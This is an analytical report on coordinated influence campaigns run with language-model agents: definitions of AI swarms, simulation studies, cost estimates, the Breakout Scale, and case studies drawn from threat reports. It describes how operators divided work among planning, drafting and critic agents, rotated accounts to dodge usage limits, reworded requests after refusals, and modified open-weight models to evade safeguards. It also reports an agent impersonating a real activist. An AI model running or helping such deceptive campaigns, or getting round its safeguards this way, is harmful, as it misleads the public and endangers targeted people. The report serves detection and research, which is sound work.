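# Deceptive narratives produced by coordinated language-model agents: how they are made, how well they work and how they are detected

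## What a coordinated language-model campaign is

A coordinated language-model campaign is an organised attempt to shift opinion or behaviour in which several AI programs share the work of planning, writing and publishing, while the people responsible stay hidden. Propagandists have long used invented people and news outlets, and software can now do much of the work.

A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that writes text in reply to instructions. An agent is a language model that has a goal, a memory and tools such as a web browser or a social media account, and can take several steps without a person directing each one. A pipeline is a fixed series of steps in which each step uses the output of the one before. It doesn't need agents; for example, a short script that requests a hundred comments, translates them and saves them to a file is a pipeline.

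Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads with intent to deceive. Misinformation is false or misleading content spread without that intent. An influence operation is an organised attempt to shift opinion or behaviour while hiding who is behind it, and it need not contain anything false. Pamment (2020), in *The EU's Role in Fighting Disinformation*, gives the examples of a leak timed to do damage and real words taken out of context. Coordinated inauthentic behaviour means accounts or sites that act together while posing as independent. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, uses the term only for efforts to manipulate public debate in which fake accounts are central.

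### Four ways to organise the work

Reports of "AI campaigns" can refer to very different arrangements. The main difference is how much a person still does.

In the simplest case, a person prompts one model, which does only part of the writing. For example, an operator asks a chatbot for an opinion column, corrects it, and sends it to a newspaper under an invented journalist's name. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* (2026) describes a Russian and an Iranian operation that used false-front journalists and a think tank. The company's earlier report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), observed that operators typically combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts.

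An operator can use a script to produce text in batches. The operator writes one request with blanks for the audience and tone, and the script runs it hundreds of times. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which small models on ordinary computers wrote short political messages in the voices of assigned personas, and software also evaluated the results. A plain batch script can produce a large and varied set of messages, but it does not react to what readers do.

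Agents with divided roles can change course during the work. For example, a planning agent might pick a local grievance, a second agent might draft posts about it, a third might send back drafts that sound foreign, and a fourth might publish the rest. An orchestrator, itself an agent or a program, assigns the tasks and collects the results. Developers of AI models already see criminals and state-backed groups working this way. According to Reuters, Anthropic wrote that most of the operations in its September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, relied on AI to execute or orchestrate the work, and it referred to "multi-agent frameworks". The report covers seven kinds of harm, including hacking and fraud, so that majority is not a count of influence operations.

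A largely autonomous swarm is a group of agents with lasting identities that coordinates, adapts to reactions and needs little human oversight. The nearest reported example is in a *New York Times* investigation, *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026). US officials and security researchers told the reporters that hundreds of agents had opened networks of fake accounts and filled them with false posts about politics, with minimal human interaction. The reporters called the campaigns crude. To be a swarm, the agents would also have to remember and adapt, as well as coordinate and act autonomously.

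The table lists features that would distinguish the four arrangements. These are inferences from how each arrangement works, and nobody has validated them as signatures.

| Arrangement | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
| A person prompting one model | The model provider's logs show single requests at irregular intervals, with corrections between them |
| A script producing batches | The logs show bursts of requests that differ in a few words; the posts share a skeleton; the accounts ignore replies |
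| Agents with divided roles | Logs or seized software contain separate instructions for each role, messages between agents, and rejected drafts |
| A largely autonomous swarm | Accounts recall their own earlier conversations and change tactics after a rebuttal or a ban, while the operator's records show no human instruction to do so |

Most of this evidence is not public. Published posts seldom show whether a team of agents produced them, since a patient person with a chatbot can produce the same variety. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues warn that coordination does not prove autonomy, and that variation between messages does not prove that a system is pursuing a goal. Open-weight models make evidence harder to obtain because anyone can download their parameters and run them privately, in which case only the operator has logs.

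Real cases will also fit more than one row. The same paper predicts that hybrid operations will come before fully autonomous ones, with people supplying strategy, local language and access to credible accounts while models supply volume, translation and variation.

### The definition of a swarm, and the argument behind it

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a policy article in the journal *Science*, define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents with five properties:

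1. The agents keep persistent identities and memory.
2. They coordinate towards shared objectives while varying tone and content.
3. They adapt in real time to engagement, to signals from the platform and to what people reply.
4. They operate with minimal human oversight.
5. They can deploy across platforms.

Older coordinated inauthentic behaviour used repetition, manual scheduling and rigid scripts to inflate a message's apparent popularity until a platform's ranking algorithm promoted it. These methods also made the coordination detectable, because investigators look for accounts whose activity is too similar to be independent. The second property on the list would remove much of that similarity.

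In October 2026 Schroeder and a partly different group of co-authors loosened the definition. Their version has five dimensions (multiplicity, coordination, persistence, adaptation and collective agency), each a matter of degree. It no longer requires reach across platforms, and it replaces "minimal human oversight" with "some degree of operational autonomy". The graded version is easier to apply to a real case, which may show tight coordination and hardly any adaptation. Under this definition, a flood of machine-written political content is not in itself a swarm, and neither is a set of accounts that reposts central messages on a fixed schedule.

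Schroeder, Cha and colleagues are most concerned about fabricated consensus. People adjust their opinions to what their peers seem to think, often more than to evidence. A crowd's judgement is informative only while its members judge independently. A swarm could place one message in many separate communities, worded to suit each one, and "like" its own posts, so that a single operator's view looks widely shared. This misleads people about how many others hold the view, even if every individual claim is true and a fact-checker would find nothing to correct.

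The components of such a campaign have been documented. The article cites evidence that generative tools have increased propaganda output without a loss of credibility, and that language models have changed deep-seated beliefs in laboratory settings. Deepfakes (synthetic imitations of real people) appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network has copied articles across hundreds of web domains that few people visit. Its main audience is plausibly the software that gathers training text for language models, but this is the article's inference about motive.

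The swarm itself is a projection, as are the single adversary running thousands of personas, the agents that map social networks to find vulnerable communities, and the millions of small experiments on wording. The authors call their pathways from swarms to democratic harm "conditional claims", which depend on whether platforms' recommendation systems, advertising markets and moderation reward coordinated messaging. They also name trends that could reduce the harm, such as a move to smaller communities and to verified news outlets. In places they are less careful. For example, they write in the present tense that human-like mimicry helps swarms evade detectors, but give no field case of a swarm that did so.

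Nine months later, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues still saw no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. This is compatible with the *New York Times* report, because a few crude campaigns by hundreds of agents can be neither fully autonomous nor large-scale. For now, the January definition is most useful as a list of features to look for.

### The 2016 comparison

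The *Science* article compares the new threat with an operation that people ran by hand. In 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation with close links to the government, used Twitter accounts that posed as Americans. According to the article, only 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and the operation had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout.

The figures come from Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*. They surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users in April 2016 and again just before the November election, then recontacted them afterwards to ask how they had voted. They also collected the posts of every account these people followed and identified those from accounts Twitter had linked to the agency. They found that 1% of respondents accounted for 70% of exposures to the agency's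 posts, counting a post as an exposure if it was available in someone's timeline, whether or not the person read it. This differs slightly from the summary in *Science*, because accounting for 70% of exposures is not the same as seeing 70% of what the agency wrote. The 70% figure is imprecise, since 1% of the sample is only about fifteen people. The evidence that exposure was concentrated among a few users is firmer, since 10% of respondents accounted for 98% of exposures.

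The researchers compared each person's answers before and after the campaign and found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in policy views, perceived polarisation or vote choice. A null result can mean that a study was too small, so they also tested how large an effect they could rule out. For 17 of 18 measures of attitude, they could rule out effects larger than a fifth of a standard deviation, which is small by the usual conventions. They estimated that the vote for Donald Trump fell by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −1.15 to +0.78, so a very small shift in either direction remains possible.

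The study was observational and covered one platform, so it cannot rule out an effect from the wider Russian effort. Eady and colleagues suggest that the campaign's largest effect may have been to convince Americans that it had worked. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues likewise decline to call the operation a complete failure, because its aims included spreading distrust.

The *Science* paper takes 2016 as evidence of the limits of human labour: people are expensive and slow, and they can test only so many messages. AI could remove those limits, but the survey points to obstacles that cheaper writing would not remove. Strong Republicans, who hardly needed persuading to vote for Trump, received about nine times as many of the agency's posts as Democrats or independents did. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's timeline held about 4 agency posts a day, against 106 from national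 news media and 35 from politicians. More output might narrow that gap in volume, but it would not correct the skew towards strong Republicans unless the agents could also find and enter the right communities, an ability that is still only projected.

### Actor, behaviour and content

*Actors, Behaviors, Content* (François, 2019) separates a campaign into three parts, which helps investigators specify which part their evidence concerns. The actor is whoever knowingly runs the campaign behind a false identity. The behaviour is the set of techniques that make a few participants look like many, such as bot networks or paid engagement. The content is what the posts contain.

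Every user can read a campaign's content, and François suggests this is probably why governments tend to regulate content. Platforms see far more of the behaviour than outsiders do because they hold the account data. Identifying the actor usually takes intelligence work of the kind that cybersecurity teams do against hackers.

In one of François's cases, the deceptive content, the coordinated behavior and the actor responsible were identified at different times. On 11 September 2014, a set of Twitter accounts spread news of toxic fumes from a chemical plant in Louisiana, with videos and a dedicated website. Officials soon established that the content was a hoax. Later it became clear that the accounts had coordinated to imitate a spreading local panic. The platforms and the US government took several more years to confirm that the Internet Research Agency had operated the accounts.

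Each detection method mainly examines a campaign's content, its behaviour or the actor behind it. Tests for machine-written text, fact-checks and watermarks (statistical patterns that a developer places in generated content) examine content. Searches for accounts that post in step examine behaviour. Payment records, technical infrastructure and a model provider's logs can help identify the actor. A positive result on one part does not settle the others. A machine-written post may come from an honest person who wanted help with the wording, and synchronised accounts may belong to real protesters. Platforms can also act on one part alone. When Facebook removed 200 pages, groups and accounts in the Philippines in 2019, it said it had done so "based on their behavior, not the content they posted".

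None of the three covers results, so Pamment adds two more headings, degree and effect. Degree is how far the material spread and whom it reached, and effect is what it changed. Counting posts, or even views, measures only degree.

An investigator has to find out how someone made the material, whether it worked, and who made it. Even when all three are known, people may still disagree about what the operation was. In September 2026 The Jerusalem Post, summarising a *New York Times* investigation, reported that the Tel Aviv company IntelEye had run roughly 1,000 fake accounts ahead of Israeli elections, using agents built on the Chinese model DeepSeek. A co-founder confirmed the accounts and the agents, and said their comments had not been very successful at boosting engagement. But the company denies that this was an influence campaign and calls the work defensive research.

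## How agents divide the work, and the traces each stage leaves

An influence campaign goes through much the same stages whoever runs it: choosing a goal and an audience, writing the material, checking it, adapting it for different readers, publishing it and assessing the results. A team of agents can split these jobs, but each handover then needs something written down, such as a brief, a draft or a list of corrections, which a person working alone with a chatbot might keep in their head. Dividing the work therefore creates evidence, though most of it stays on the operator's computers or in a model provider's logs.

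The real examples below come from the nine influence operations in Anthropic's September 2026 threat report. In these operations, people usually set the talking points and approved the results, and the model wrote and rewrote the text. The report's phrase "multi-agent frameworks" comes from its chapter on hacking, and the influence operations show less division of labour between agents than the phrase might suggest. The evidence on full teams of agents comes from simulations.

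### The stages in order

**Planning.** A single call to a model can produce a campaign plan, but a planning agent can also hold a goal over weeks, break it into tasks and revise them. The typical trace is planning text that an operator reuses. In an operation that Anthropic linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates, a single "doctrine" file gave the model the same mission in hundreds of sessions and named the senior officials who were to receive the work. Iranian operators had the model write campaign plans and persona systems, and some of their documents carried the footer of the institution they worked for. Planning documents can help identify the actor, but they may be missing. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic started with finished templates, which suggests that most of the planning took place elsewhere.

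**Drafting.** Extra drafting agents mainly add volume, because many can work at once, and continuity, because each has the history of its own persona. Drafting this way leaves regular patterns. LKM Company, a French advertising agency that ran about 70 fake news sites, requested every article in the same data format, with exact character limits and three or four internal links. An operator in Bangladesh used a program that asked for 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 image descriptions at a time. A Kenyan operator ordered posts in batches of exactly 50. Readers never see the batches, but a fixed length or a link in every fifth post can remain in the published text. Templates alone are not evidence of deception, since the Kenyan operator used the same one, word for word, to advertise shops.

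**Criticism and revision.** A critic agent checks another agent's draft against a checklist and sends it back. Hu and colleagues, for example, built a system with a Writer, an Editor and a Director. A critic that runs on the same model as the writer may miss the same faults. This stage leaves a trace in the differences between drafts, which can be unusually valuable. In one operation tied to Russian state media, the model had marked certain claims as unverified, and the operator told it to remove the caveats and present everything as confirmed. The earlier draft is evidence that the operator knew the claims were unconfirmed, which bears on intent, and the published article contains no sign of this. Humans can also review drafts. In an operation that Anthropic linked to the exiled Iranian opposition group MEK, correctors passed content up to managers, and a committee approved it.

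**Adaptation to audiences.** A single model call can write five versions of a story, but a separate agent for each audience can also keep notes on local language, grievances and what readers have already been told. Versions made this way tend to share the same source and facts, with different slants. LKM's system rewrote individual news stories with opposite political slants for different countries. On 11 September 2025 its sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other, with the tone altered for each region. Real newspapers also print the same news-agency story within minutes, so this trace needs supporting evidence, such as hidden common ownership. A sponsor's vocabulary can also survive adaptation. The MEK-linked accounts mostly replaced the 2022 protest slogan "Woman, Life, Freedom" with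 the group's own variant, "Woman, Resistance, Freedom".

**Publication.** An agent with access to accounts or a website can publish text, reply to comments and keep to a schedule, while a model call only returns text. This stage leaves the most evidence for outsiders, and methods for finding linked accounts start from that evidence. LKM registered its domains within ten weeks in mid-2025 and hosted them together, and most of its commenting accounts were created in June and July of that year. The operator in Bangladesh used a second script to queue videos on YouTube well in advance.

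**Measurement and adjustment.** A standing agent could differ most from a single model call at this stage, because a single call gets no feedback on its text. An agent that reads likes, replies and account bans can change the next day's instructions. This stage leaves dashboards and dated changes of guidance as traces. A Turkish company's platform for manipulating Malaysian politics had dashboards that counted the likes and views its own fake accounts generated, and a setting for how many artificial views each target should get. A system that adjusted to those counts would be responding to engagement it had faked itself. Anthropic could not verify the totals.

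| Stage | What a separate agent adds over one model call | Trace an investigator may find |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Keeps a goal over weeks and splits it into tasks | Doctrine files reused across sessions; documents that name a sponsor or recipient |
| Drafting | Works in parallel, with a history for each persona | Fixed batch sizes, formats and lengths |
| Criticism and revision | Reads the draft afresh and can reject it | Rejected drafts; caveats that disappear between versions |
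| Adaptation to audiences | Remembers what each audience has already read | Articles with one skeleton and several slants; a sponsor's vocabulary |
| Publication | Uses accounts and sites, and answers replies | Registration dates close together; shared hosting; queued posts |
| Measurement and adjustment | Feeds results back into the plan | Dashboards; many accounts changing theme soon after the same event |

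The middle column follows from how these systems work. Nobody has measured the gain at each stage in a real campaign.

### Shared memory and the orchestrator

A language model keeps no information from one call to the next. An agent appears to remember things because software saves text and puts it back into the model's input. Private memory might hold one persona's biography and past conversations. Shared memory is a file or database that several agents read, and often write to, so that they all work from the same facts and rules.

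Anthropic found operators keeping lists of banned words, approved sources and standing rules in files of this kind. Because the rules were stored centrally, the people who produced content didn't need to coordinate with or even know one another. A lack of messages between two operators therefore doesn't show that they were independent. In the MEK-linked operation, people used a shared agent platform where each workspace had its own long-term memory. One of them loaded the group's founding doctrine there for others to reuse. Anthropic found the same playbook in every workspace, although the people behind the workspaces shared no account infrastructure.

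Shared memory is risky for the operator because a mistake in it reaches every agent that reads it. If twenty apparently unrelated accounts misspell the same name or cite the same invented figure, they may be drawing on a common file. They may also have copied a public post, or used the same model, which made the same mistake each time.

The orchestrator may be a simple program that calls each agent in turn, or an agent that reads progress reports and decides what to do next. In both of the simulations described below, the coordinating agent never posts in public. The platform therefore has the least direct evidence about the agent with the most influence over the campaign, and outsiders have to infer its existence from accounts that change their behavior at the same time.

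Agents can also coordinate without an orchestrator, by pursuing a common goal and reacting to what the others do. Schroeder and colleagues, in their *Science* article, expect a mixture of the two, in which agents adapt locally and synchronise with a central node from time to time. This would make it harder to distinguish commanded behaviour from emergent behaviour. An investigator could in principle obtain the plan behind a centrally directed operation, but without central direction the record may contain only the original instructions and the agents' public interactions. Emergent coordination does not remove responsibility, because a person still wrote those instructions.

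### Coordination among ten campaign agents

*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Ye and colleagues, The Web Conference, 2026) tested how much central direction adds to a campaign. The simulated network was modelled on X and had 50 agents, all running on the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B. Ten were campaign agents, instructed to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag that only they knew at the start. The other 40 played ordinary users, with profiles drawn from real Twitter users in the 2020 US election; half leaned towards the campaign's views and half against. In each of 50 steps, an agent saw recommended posts and could post, comment, re-share or follow.

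The researchers compared three regimes:

- **Common goal.** The campaign agents knew the objective but not who else was pursuing it.
- **Knowledge of teammates.** They also received the names of the other campaign agents.
- **Collective decisions.** Every five steps they also held a private discussion with figures on their recent performance. Each proposed three recommendations, and an orchestrator counted them, ranked the five most popular and sent the list back to everyone.

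The table gives the main results. Density is the share of possible comment and re-share links that formed among the campaign agents. Text similarity measures how close posts are in meaning, using numerical representations of the text, and re-sharing overlap measures how much pairs of agents re-shared the same posts. Both approach 1 as the match becomes complete.

| Measure | Common goal | Knowledge of teammates | Collective decisions | Ordinary agents |
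|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network density | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.45–0.47 |
| Text similarity | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.64 |
| Re-sharing overlap | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Share of original posts with the hashtag | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.54 | – |
| Re-shares by ordinary agents per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 | – |

The share of campaign agents' re-shares that went to each other's posts rose from 83% in the first regime to about 95% in the other two. Ordinary agents left about one comment for every three campaign posts in all three regimes, and the campaign's audience became no more diverse.

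Most rows are averages over ten runs, but the hashtag and audience re-share rows may still be averages over three. An earlier version under the same title, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), used three runs, and its figures for those two rows are identical, including the spread between runs where reported, while the other rows changed slightly. The hashtag row is also weak evidence because it covers all posts, including those of the ten agents whose job was to use the hashtag, and because the standard deviation in the common-goal regime was 0.19, larger than the rise from 0.42 to 0.54.

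Orlando and colleagues conclude that knowing one's teammates does nearly as much as deliberating with them, though this holds only for some measures. Knowing teammates produced the entire rise in density, but only about a fifth of the rise in text similarity and about two fifths of the rises in re-sharing overlap and hashtag use. So knowing teammates was enough to determine who interacted with whom, while deliberation had more effect on what the agents said and re-shared.

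The names had such a large effect partly because of the instructions that came with them. In the second regime, the instructions told agents to coordinate actively with the people on the list and consider what teammates were doing, and described coordination as "not optional". The experiment therefore compares a team ordered to cooperate with the same team plus meetings, and does not isolate the effect of knowing who the teammates are.

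Much of the remaining coordination probably happened through the feed. Campaign agents could see which of their teammates' posts were gaining attention, and they copied or re-shared those. One agent wrote that it re-shared a post because several teammates had already engaged with it. This explanation fits the pattern, although a model's stated reason for an action does not prove what caused it. The public feed worked as a shared memory, so the agents had less need of a private channel.

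Another possible explanation is that the ten agents had few links left to add. They can have only 90 directed links among them, and at a density of 0.90 they already had about 81, so meetings could hardly add more. A larger run was far from this limit. With 100 campaign agents among 500, over 300 steps and with each agent rarely active, density was 0.028, 0.044 and 0.048 in the three regimes, and the names still accounted for four fifths of the rise. Re-sharing overlap went from 0.28 to 0.32 to 0.40, so deliberation again mattered more than the names for re-sharing overlap. This was a single simulation, so it doesn't show how much these numbers vary between runs.

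These results have serious limits as a guide to real platforms. One account in five belonged to the campaign, and there was no moderation or account suspension. All the results come from one model and one hashtag, and smaller models often failed to write usable campaign posts. The audience consisted of language models, so an "adoption" means that a model playing a voter used a hashtag. Orlando and colleagues therefore present the results as comparisons between regimes, not estimates of real impact.

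Their university's press article, *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (Ballon, 2026), goes further. It quotes Luca Luceri, one of the researchers, as saying that the threat is "already technically possible" and that automated campaigns could be much harder to detect. The simulation supports the claim about coordination but did not test detection. If anything, its results suggest that such campaigns might be easier to detect, because the better-coordinated teams re-shared the same posts about three times as much as ordinary agents did and kept nearly all their re-shares inside the group. In the same article, the researchers advise platforms to look for this sort of joint behaviour. But the published instructions did not ask the agents to hide their connections, and a real operator might.

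### IO Factory and its belief scores

In *IO Factory*, Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) built a much larger simulation. Three of them also co-wrote the *Science* article on swarms. A manager agent directs the campaign by reading summaries of its progress and sending private guidance to "operator" agents, which run the public accounts. The campaign has ten phases: reconnaissance, narrative design, infrastructure, content production, laundering (passing material through other accounts to obscure its source), integration into existing conversations, amplification, absorption, adaptation and evaluation. Campaign messages first appear in the fourth phase. Before that, the only public sign is operators establishing their accounts, which a defender who looks only for messages will miss.

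The main experiments used 10,000 simulated civilians. Each experiment had 13 matched pairs of runs, one with 1,000 operators and a manager and one with neither. One campaign tried to raise both trust in Russia and support for eating insects, and another tried to lower trust in public institutions. "Directional lift" measures how much further the civilians' average score moved in the intended direction than it did in the matched run without operators. On a scale from 0 to 10, the lift was 0.130 for Russia, 0.132 for insects and 0.336 for institutions. A larger run, with 100,000 civilians and 10,000 operators, tested only whether the software could work at that size.

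These scores do not measure anyone's beliefs. When a civilian encounters a post, a language model acting as judge rates the post's relevance, stance and persuasiveness, and its own confidence. If the post counts as relevant, a formula then changes the civilian's score:

*change = persuasiveness × trust in the source × the civilian's own weight × a reduction for repeats × update rate × direction × the judge's confidence*

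The researchers set the update rate. Doubling it would double each such change, until scores reached the end of the scale, without making any person more persuadable. The results depend just as much on the judge. In the institutions campaign, 90.4% of processed exposures changed a score, compared with 33.5% for Russia and 29.3% for insects, which helps explain the larger lift for institutions. The runs used one model, Gemma 4 31B, so the judge rated posts that the same model had written.

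All three lifts were statistically significant (p < 0.001), so the simulation reliably gives such a result when rerun under the same rules. Significance does not show whether the rules describe how people behave, and Olejnik and colleagues state that they are not estimating real-world persuasion. The runs also do not show what the manager contributed, because the comparison runs had no operators. The lift therefore combines the effect of adding 1,000 accounts with the effect of directing them.

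The software records separately whether a post existed, whether a civilian could see it, whether the civilian encountered it, and whether the encounter changed a score. This separation is useful to an investigator because accounts of real campaigns often treat a post's existence as evidence that it had an effect.

### What an article costs

A rough calculation shows how much several rounds of agent review add to the cost of an article. Developers charge for model use by the token, a piece of text that averages about three quarters of an English word, so an 800-word article is about 1,100 tokens. The calculation assumes $5 per million tokens the model reads and $25 per million it writes. These are round figures, not any developer's actual prices, and a tenfold error would not change the conclusion.

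In a single call, the model reads 2,000 tokens of instructions and source material and writes the article. Reading costs 1 cent and writing costs 2.75 cents, for a total of 3.75 cents.

Suppose that a planning agent writes a 500-token brief and a second agent drafts the article. In each of three rounds, a critic then writes 500 tokens of comments and the writer produces a complete new version. If each of these eight calls has 5,000 tokens of input, including the shared memory and earlier drafts, the input totals 40,000 tokens and costs 20 cents. The output totals 6,400 tokens and costs 16 cents. The article therefore costs 36 cents, nearly ten times as much as the single call. Many models also write long hidden reasoning before they answer, which operators pay for too. With 5,000 tokens of reasoning per call, the total would rise to $1.36.

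The figure for the human writer is based on an assumed two hours of work at $20 an hour. The last column multiplies each figure by 8,913, the minimum number of articles that Anthropic attributes to the LKM network.

| Method | One article | 8,913 articles |
|---|---|---|
| Single model call | $0.04 | about $330 |
| Three rounds of agent review | $0.36 | about $3,200 |
| Human writer, two hours | $40 | about $357,000 |

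Review by critic agents makes the text ten times as expensive, but it is still cheap. Paying a person to check each article for ten minutes would cost over $3 per article, several times more than all the agents together. Operators therefore have a reason to replace human editors with critic agents, even if the agents are worse editors.

The cost of producing text used to keep small operators out. Few advertising agencies could have paid for the thousands of articles that LKM's network published in about 20 languages. But those articles mostly drew little observable engagement. The Internet Research Agency had a similar problem in 2016 with human writers, when its posts were a small part of what most users could see. Cheaper text makes it easier for small operators to start, but they still have trouble getting attention, as larger operators did.

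Accounts are scarcer than text, because platforms delete them and each one needs upkeep. The Malaysian platform gave its roughly 1,000 accounts a period of ordinary-looking activity before using them. Several of the operations in Anthropic's report still acquired hundreds of accounts. An audience is harder to get than accounts. Among the report's nine cases, the widest genuine reach came when state media, including radio and global television, carried the material to their existing audiences. This partly reflects selection, because Anthropic, as a model provider, sees operations early and shut down several before they could build a following.

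Generated text might yet help to win an audience if agents use it for conversation instead of articles. Long exchanges with individuals used to take a person hours. In the MEK-linked operation, the model read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist to copy his style, then held live political conversations with his contacts, which gave the operators an audience that already trusted him.

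## What documented campaigns did and how far they reached

Published reports on a campaign usually give its size in accounts, articles or followers. These figures show how much the operators produced, but not whether anyone outside the operation passed it on. Investigators commonly use the Breakout Scale to rate that.

### The Breakout Scale

*The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020) presents a scale for people investigating operations that are still running. These investigators can't yet measure changes in opinion and rarely know what the operators want, but they can see where a message travels. A campaign must reach a community before it can change that community's beliefs, so investigators look for the insertion point, where the operators first plant a message, and then for breakout moments, when people outside the operation carry it to a new community, platform or medium.

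| Category | What has happened | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | The message stays in one community on one platform | A Polish campaign produced 15,000 tweets within minutes in 2017 and died out in a couple of hours |
| Two | The message spreads between communities on one platform, or sits on several platforms without spreading | A pro-Chinese network ran hundreds of accounts and channels on three platforms, and only its own members reacted |
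| Three | The message spreads to new communities on several platforms | The "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory, before the mainstream press covered it |
| Four | Traditional media carry the message | Reuters briefly reported a false story about Qatar's World Cup from a fake Iranian website |
| Five | A celebrity or politician repeats it | The actor Woody Harrelson shared a false claim about 5G and COVID-19 |
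| Six | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence | Senior Democratic Party staff resigned after Russian hackers' leaks in 2016 |

The scale categorizes an operation at one moment, so the operation can later move up or down. It counts only organic spread, which makes it harder to inflate than a view count. News outlets reported that up to 126 million American Facebook users could have seen posts by Russia's Internet Research Agency. Nimmo objects that this figure left out every other platform and did not measure how often anyone saw the posts.

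A higher category does not always mean a larger audience, and it is not evidence that opinions changed. Nimmo puts the agency in Category Six for May 2016, when it organised two opposing rallies in Houston and invited people to bring guns. Fewer than a dozen anti-Muslim protesters and an estimated 60 counter-protesters came. Eady and colleagues found no meaningful change in attitudes among the Twitter users exposed to the agency's posts that year.

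### Fabricated news in Bangladesh

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that one person in the Gaibandha District of Bangladesh ran a fake-news operation supporting the Awami League, a party that lost power after the 2024 uprising. The stories accused the party's opponents of being foreign agents. Anthropic found no proof that the party directed or funded the work.

The operator generated at least 1,500 headlines, 300 false stories and 1,500 image descriptions. The program produced a fixed number of items per run, so these totals amount to about a hundred runs. The operator rotated through 29 accounts with Claude, Anthropic's model, to get around usage limits and detection. The number of accounts does not measure the campaign's reach, because these were not social media accounts.

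After the program wrote the text, the material moved through fixed cloud folders, software turned it into audio and video, and a second script queued the videos on YouTube. The operator built this system, tuned it towards emotionally charged topics and chose rural party supporters with limited literacy as the audience. The operator also wrote that "no one knows the news is fake", which is unusually direct evidence of intent to deceive.

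This campaign used a script to produce content in batches. Anthropic describes it as semi-autonomous, with minimal human oversight, which is one of the five properties in the January definition of a swarm. But that property doesn't distinguish a swarm from a scheduled script, which also needs little oversight. The operators also couldn't use videos queued months ahead to respond to a rebuttal.

Investigators saw matching videos on several channels and profiles across Facebook, YouTube and TikTok, but found no evidence of a wider audience. Anthropic put the operation in Category Three, although Nimmo's definition places material that appears on several platforms without spreading in Category Two. Category Three would be right if some of the channels belonged to outsiders who had picked up the videos, but the investigation did not establish this. Anthropic also gave Category Three to the operation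 it linked to United Arab Emirates officials, because it ran across several platforms. Comparing cases therefore requires checking the reason for each rating as well as the number.

### An election platform in Malaysia

Anthropic linked the Malaysian platform to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company that sold access to it. The platform combined census data, election results and millions of voter records to target all 222 parliamentary constituencies with messages about race, religion and royalty. It managed a fake news site, Malaysia Pulse, and about 1,000 fake accounts on X.

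Software kept the accounts looking active and inflated engagement on chosen posts. For the news site, it collected real Malaysian articles, had the model rewrite them several times and published them under invented bylines. It also removed the attribution from Russian and Chinese state-aligned media and republished it. Human operators chose the targets, set the number of artificial views and commissioned dossiers of false allegations against an opposition politician and civil-society groups. When Claude refused a request, the operators negotiated milder wording and continued.

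The closest arrangement is again a script producing batches, here with a control panel for customers. The operators used an agent, Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, to build the dashboards, but the published evidence doesn't show that agents ran the 1,000 accounts or decided what to post.

Anthropic put the campaign in Category Two because it found no spread into real communities. One request was for a million artificial views on the prime minister's account, though Anthropic does not trace the request to him. Even if the platform delivered all of them, they would not count as a breakout, because no new person would have shared anything. They could still mislead a journalist who mistook the view count for popularity. A YouTube channel linked to the operation had published only one video.

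### A shared agent in an Iranian opposition network

People did more of the daily work in the operation that Anthropic linked to the exiled Iranian opposition group MEK. At least four of these people worked for official media outlets of the National Council of Resistance of Iran, MEK's political front. They shared an agent called "Viktor", which could keep producing material from its persistent memory files without a person directing each session.

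The operation collected posts from more than 500 social media channels and sorted individuals inside Iran by city, age, occupation, politics and arrest history. It analysed about 52,000 archived messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of people. An automated pipeline coordinated the posting schedules of several networks of Instagram accounts. Human operators assigned the tasks, including impersonating a real activist, and corrected and approved the drafts.

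This case fits "agents with divided roles" better than the other arrangements, but only loosely. Each workspace on the agent platform had its own memory, which a script doesn't have. But most of the known division of labour was between people, and there is no description in the published account of agents handing work to one another. It also wasn't a largely autonomous swarm, because it involved human approval.

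Anthropic chose Category Two because the material travelled through the network's amplifier accounts and its own media, which included television and radio, and because it could not confirm how much real engagement those accounts drew. Yet it put a Russian operation in the Central African Republic in Category Four, partly because of daily broadcasts on a radio station that the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, had created. Local news outlets also carried that material, which helps justify the higher rating, but the two ratings leave it unclear whether an operation's own broadcaster counts as a breakout.

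The Breakout Scale is also a poor fit for the most dangerous part of the case, in which the impersonating accounts sent a fabricated news headline to more than 30 of the activist's contacts. Few people received it, but they thought it came from someone they knew, and people inside Iran could face serious consequences for political contacts. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that the scale works for campaigns that seek to go viral but misses those that work through relationships. The paper proposes also assessing individual conversations between people and AI, how far an operation has become part of a community, and the information contained in models themselves.

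### Campaigns that agents reportedly ran

In a *New York Times* investigation published on 18 September 2026, Frenkel, Tan and Volz described much less human involvement. According to The Jerusalem Post's summary, US officials said this was one of the first times that agents built on Chinese models had handled every stage of an online campaign, from opening accounts to coordinating messages. The accounts were on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok. US intelligence agencies and security experts traced the campaigns to state-backed groups in China and Iran and to two private Israeli firms.

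The operators used open-weight models, which they could modify so that the agents would evade safeguards against fake users. Using them privately would also leave no logs with an AI company.

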